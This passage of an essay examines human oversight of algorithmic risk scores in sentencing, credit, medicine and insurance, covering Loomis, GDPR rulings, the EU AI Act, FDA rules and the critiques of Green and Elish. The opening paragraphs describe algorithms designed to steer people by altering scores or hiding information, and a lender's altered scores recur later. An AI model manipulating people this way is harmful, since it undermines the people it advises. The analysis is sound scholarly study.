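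People may also realise that the algorithm is designed to steer them. Xu and Dean analyse what happens when the person knows this and adjusts for it. The algorithm can then convey only a range that contains its preferred decision, because the person would discount anything more exact. If a lender alters its scores to steer its managers, they could learn less from those scores than from unaltered scores.

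A designer can influence a person's decision without reporting a false number, by choosing which information to show. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who could use three tests. The first is the most informative, but the doctor greatly overestimates its importance. The doctor's average squared error is 0.25 with all three tests and 0.09 with only the second and third, so an algorithm designed to get the best prediction today should hide the first test. But then the doctor can't learn how much weight to give it. If one use is enough to learn a test, showing all three gives a smaller total error over three or more patients.

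Noti and colleagues note that there is no formal difference here between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them, but disclosure makes a practical difference. Participants in the hiring game could see exactly when their algorithm would recommend rejection, so the advice about type E did not deceive them. A court that gave advice selectively could likewise publish its rule for doing so and show judges the plain risk estimate on request. Judges who received no advice would then know whether the defendant was low risk or the advice would not have been useful.

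## Who answers for the decision in law

In sentencing, credit and medicine, courts and lawmakers mostly require a human decision, but they differ over how much the person must do beyond signing and who is liable when the decision is wrong. For example, if a loan manager signs a refusal letter after working from scores designed to steer him, they have to settle whether his signature makes him the decision maker.

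### State v. Loomis

The leading American case on risk scores in court concerns sentencing. Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

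Loomis argued that this denied him due process, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret and partly because a score describes a group of people rather than one person. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge without a dissent but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may use them to find low-risk people who could stay out of prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether supervision would be safe. These uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds that a person can't be supervised safely will usually choose prison.

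Every report containing COMPAS scores must now list these limits and carry five warnings: the company keeps secret how the tool weighs its inputs; the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals; some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk; nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin; and its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The court expected officials to update the warnings as new research appeared.

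The court also expected judges to notice circumstances the tool does not register and to use discretion similar to that of corrections staff. Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because of such circumstances. But a predicted rate of disagreement is not evidence that people will disagree in the right cases, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study did not disagree in the right cases.

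A judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, to show that the score did not determine it. Independent factors are hard to find because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. The judge in Loomis's case said that Loomis's record suggested he would do badly under supervision, and that the high scores "reinforced" this. If the scores were high mainly because of the record, the judge was counting the same facts twice, and a written explanation that listed the record and the scores separately would still look proper.

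The test is also hard to fail, because an appeal court can't observe what the judge would have done without the score. Suppose a judge imprisons people whose risk of reoffending seems to exceed 50%. A defendant's record suggests 45%, but a high score persuades the judge that the risk is 55%. The score has changed the sentence, yet the judge can still justify prison by citing the record and the seriousness of the crime. The judge in the Wisconsin case said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the state's Supreme Court accepted his word. An experiment like the one in Dane County can measure how often a score changes decisions, but not whether it changed the decision about a particular defendant.

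Two justices wrote separately about this weakness. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and that the court had then refused a brief from the company that made it.

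The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the limits would hold. In a ProPublica article that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, he said that a high score will, all else being equal, make a minimum sentence or release much less likely. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the warnings call for scepticism without indicating how much. A judge who reads that some studies found racial bias can't tell whether to lower a score of 8 to 7 or ignore the score.

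Someone whom a judge wrongly imprisons because of a score can appeal, but will find it hard to sue anyone. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial decisions, and the tool's makers may also be hard to hold liable. In New Jersey, a mother sued the foundation behind the PSA after a man released under the state's new bail system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the PSA was not a "product" under state law, so she could not hold its makers liable as manufacturers.

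### When a credit score counts as the decision

European data protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions that no person makes. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

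Because of the word "solely", an organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected the argument that a credit agency decides nothing when it scores a loan applicant. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay, and a bank then decides whether to lend, so SCHUFA could attribute the decision to the bank, and the bank could attribute it to its employee. The case arose from the complaint of an applicant who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

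The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the law's protection, and noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

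The ruling's test depends on how a person uses the score, which is an improvement on asking only whether a person was present. But agreeing with a score doesn't prove that the person relied on it, as the Dane County trial showed. If a loan officer would have refused nearly all the same applicants without seeing the score, the score changed little. To find out, a bank would have to hide the score in some cases. The phrase "draws strongly" also sets no threshold, so a bank whose staff overturn one refusal in ten can't be sure whether they draw strongly on the score.

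### The right to an explanation

A second case settled what people may learn about their own scores. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. She asked how the agency had reached its assessment. The administrative court in Vienna referred the dispute to the CJEU, which decided *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that February.

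A credit agency must explain to the person it scored the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be clear enough for that person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over a formula would not achieve that. The court suggested that an agency might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

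For example, an agency could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. She might reply that the address record is wrong, or that she moved because her landlord sold the building. The first reply corrects a recorded input, and the second supplies an unobserved variable. Without the explanation, she couldn't have known that either was worth mentioning.

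An agency that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Loomis had no such procedure. He could check the 21 answers about his criminal history on the COMPAS report, but neither he nor the judges could find out how much each answer counted.

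### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

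Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that combines a score with human judgement must take its reasons for refusing credit from the stage at which the applicant failed. Suppose a model passes an applicant, and a loan officer then refuses her because her employer is about to close. The refusal letter has to give the officer's reason, and can't cite a short credit history that the model had already accepted. The lender therefore has to state the officer's private information, and the applicant can dispute it if it is false.

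The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, said in a 2022 circular that a complicated model does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. That duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whether or not the bureau keeps its guidance in force. An applicant can sue a lender that breaks the law for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

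These duties apply to every refusal, so an American lender gains nothing by adding a nominal human reviewer. But a truthful list of reasons shows only what counted against the applicant, not whether the model or the officer predicted well.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than either regime because it regulates how people oversee the algorithm. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it.

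Authority matters because an employee who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from a score may have little of it. Awareness is a weaker safeguard. In the experiments described earlier, reminding people what a model lacked made no significant difference to accuracy, and people improved most when they made their own prediction before seeing the score. A maker could build that sequence into its software, but Article 14 does not require it to. Neither article requires evidence that the overseers' interventions make decisions more accurate.

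These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on which annex of the Act a system is classed as high-risk under. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and National Law Review gives credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those on medical devices.

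| System | Route to high-risk status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Score that helps a judge apply the law to the facts of a case | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Police score for the risk of reoffending | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit score for an individual | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that sorts emergency calls | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Warning score that is a medical device needing outside certification | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

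A proposal during the negotiations would have moved medical devices out of the Act's main regime, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final text kept them in. The Commission can still limit some duties, including those in Article 14, if product law already gives equal protection. It cannot limit the duties in Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

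If a model of credit-scoring software is on the market before December 2027, the rules do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include those built for courts, must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A lender that does not change its older software could therefore use it for years without the oversight that Article 14 requires, though the GDPR would still apply.

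The Omnibus also weakened one of the Act's general duties. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Parliament and Council specified that organisations need not guarantee a particular level of understanding. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26 applies only to the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Software that clinicians can check

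In the United States, whether a hospital score needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis for it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and must support a clinician's decision. It must also let the clinician "independently review the basis" of the advice, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on the software.

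A doctor could carry out such a review of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for digestive bleeding by checking its few inputs against the chart and adding up the points, but could not do the same for eCARTv5 while a patient is deteriorating. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for urgent decisions as a device, partly because hurried clinicians are more prone to automation bias. The agency relaxed other parts of its guidance in January 2026. For instance, it said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

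The legal test is whether the software lets clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, even if they never open the page that shows it. A doctor who knows the inputs can spot a wrong fact and avoid counting a correct one twice, which helps with two problems discussed earlier.

### Malpractice and the ignored warning

When a patient is harmed, a malpractice court generally asks whether the clinician did what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen explained in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019 that a doctor who harms a patient by following an algorithm's advice to depart from standard care therefore risks liability, while one who rejects that advice and gives standard care usually avoids it, even if the algorithm was right. This encourages doctors to use an algorithm to confirm what they would have done anyway, which removes most of the algorithm's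 value.

Jurors may be more tolerant of doctors who follow unusual AI advice than the legal analysis suggests, as participants were in a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who had received an AI's advice on a drug dose and then harmed the patient. They judged whether the doctor had acted reasonably. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no comparable benefit.

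The problem is worse for radiologists because the AI's finding stays in the record. In an experiment Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient against the radiologist if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants in the brain-bleed case were less inclined to blame the radiologist for rejecting the AI's finding if they also learned how often it raised false alarms.

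The survey respondents answered individually, without hearing experts or deliberating as a jury would, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The incentive they suggest is still plausible. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, three of them correctly, and a radiologist dismisses all 100 flags. The 97 correct dismissals will never come before a jury, but the other three patients can each show that the radiologist ignored a warning from the software. A cautious radiologist might therefore follow up every flag, and patients and insurers would bear most of the cost of the 97 needless investigations.

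The software's maker may soon share more of the liability in Europe. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable if it is defective. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. A patient harmed by defective warning software could claim under it, but someone refused a loan or kept in jail because of a score could not claim for that loss alone.

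### Who decides whether insurance will pay

American health insurers use algorithms to help decide which treatments to pay for, and patients have gone to court over who really makes those decisions. One such algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families accused UnitedHealth of using these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors. They alleged that the company pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

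In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told patients in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so it may have broken that promise if software made them instead. The judge did not decide whether it had.

The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, about 200 of every 100,000 denials are appealed, and at least 180 of those appeals end in the patient's favour. That would be strong evidence against the appealed denials but weak evidence about the other 99,800, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. This is the selective labels problem again, with the patient's decision to appeal in place of the judge's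 decision to release.

California addressed the same question in 2024 with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. Under the law, an algorithm may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law also forbids insurers to use an algorithm that bases its determination solely on group data. UnitedHealth's nursing-home cases involve Medicare Advantage, the private plans under the federal programme for older people. Federal law largely displaces state rules for these plans, but federal regulations also require decisions based on the individual's circumstances.

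A physician can sign a denial without looking at those circumstances. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California's law would require a reviewer to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time, and an insurer's records may show only that a doctor approved the denial.

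### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the prediction experiments with online workers, argues that rules like these do harm even when people obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may override it, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviews the evidence that people defer too much to automated advice and override it poorly, and concludes that they mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect.

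Second, he argues that if a tool is too inaccurate or too biased to make a decision alone, a promise of human oversight can make it acceptable without improving it. The agency can tell critics that a person decides, and the vendor can blame that person for errors. *Loomis* fits this description. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS, including the lack of any validation in Wisconsin, but allowed judges to use it because they would exercise discretion. The AI Act has a similar provision. It bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, but permits tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

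Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He does not propose to let algorithms decide alone.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only that a valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had misread the situation.

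A nurse who misses one correct alert among dozens of false ones is in a similar position, and so is a loan manager whose employer has adjusted the scores to steer him. The comparison fits an American judge less well, because the judge can ignore the score and can't be sued. It also leaves out the protection a score can give. Kentucky judges apparently felt safer being lenient when the legislature recommended it, and mock jurors judged doctors less harshly when they accepted standard advice. People seem most likely to take the blame when they override a recommendation, even though oversight rules are meant to encourage overrides.

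### What a person can still provide

One reply to Green is that there are reasons besides accuracy to have a person decide. Someone who faces jail or loses medical care can ask a judge or a physician to hear an objection, state reasons and change the result. An appeal court can overturn a sentence if the stated reasons are unlawful, even though it can't verify that they were the real ones. Green could answer that this doesn't require an official to oversee every score. A reviewer who hears only contested cases, as Article 22 provides, might work better, because the affected person brings the missing facts. But this wouldn't help people who don't appeal, and the families in the nH Predict case say that almost no one does.

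The reply based on unobserved variables is stronger when the person knows things the algorithm doesn't, as the child-abuse hotline workers did. In California, *Kowalczyk* requires judges to consider what a defendant can afford, so a rule taking bail decisions away from judges would exclude the only people able to apply that requirement.

Green demands evidence that a particular form of oversight works. Neither reply provides it, and even a trial as long as Dane County's may fail to produce it.
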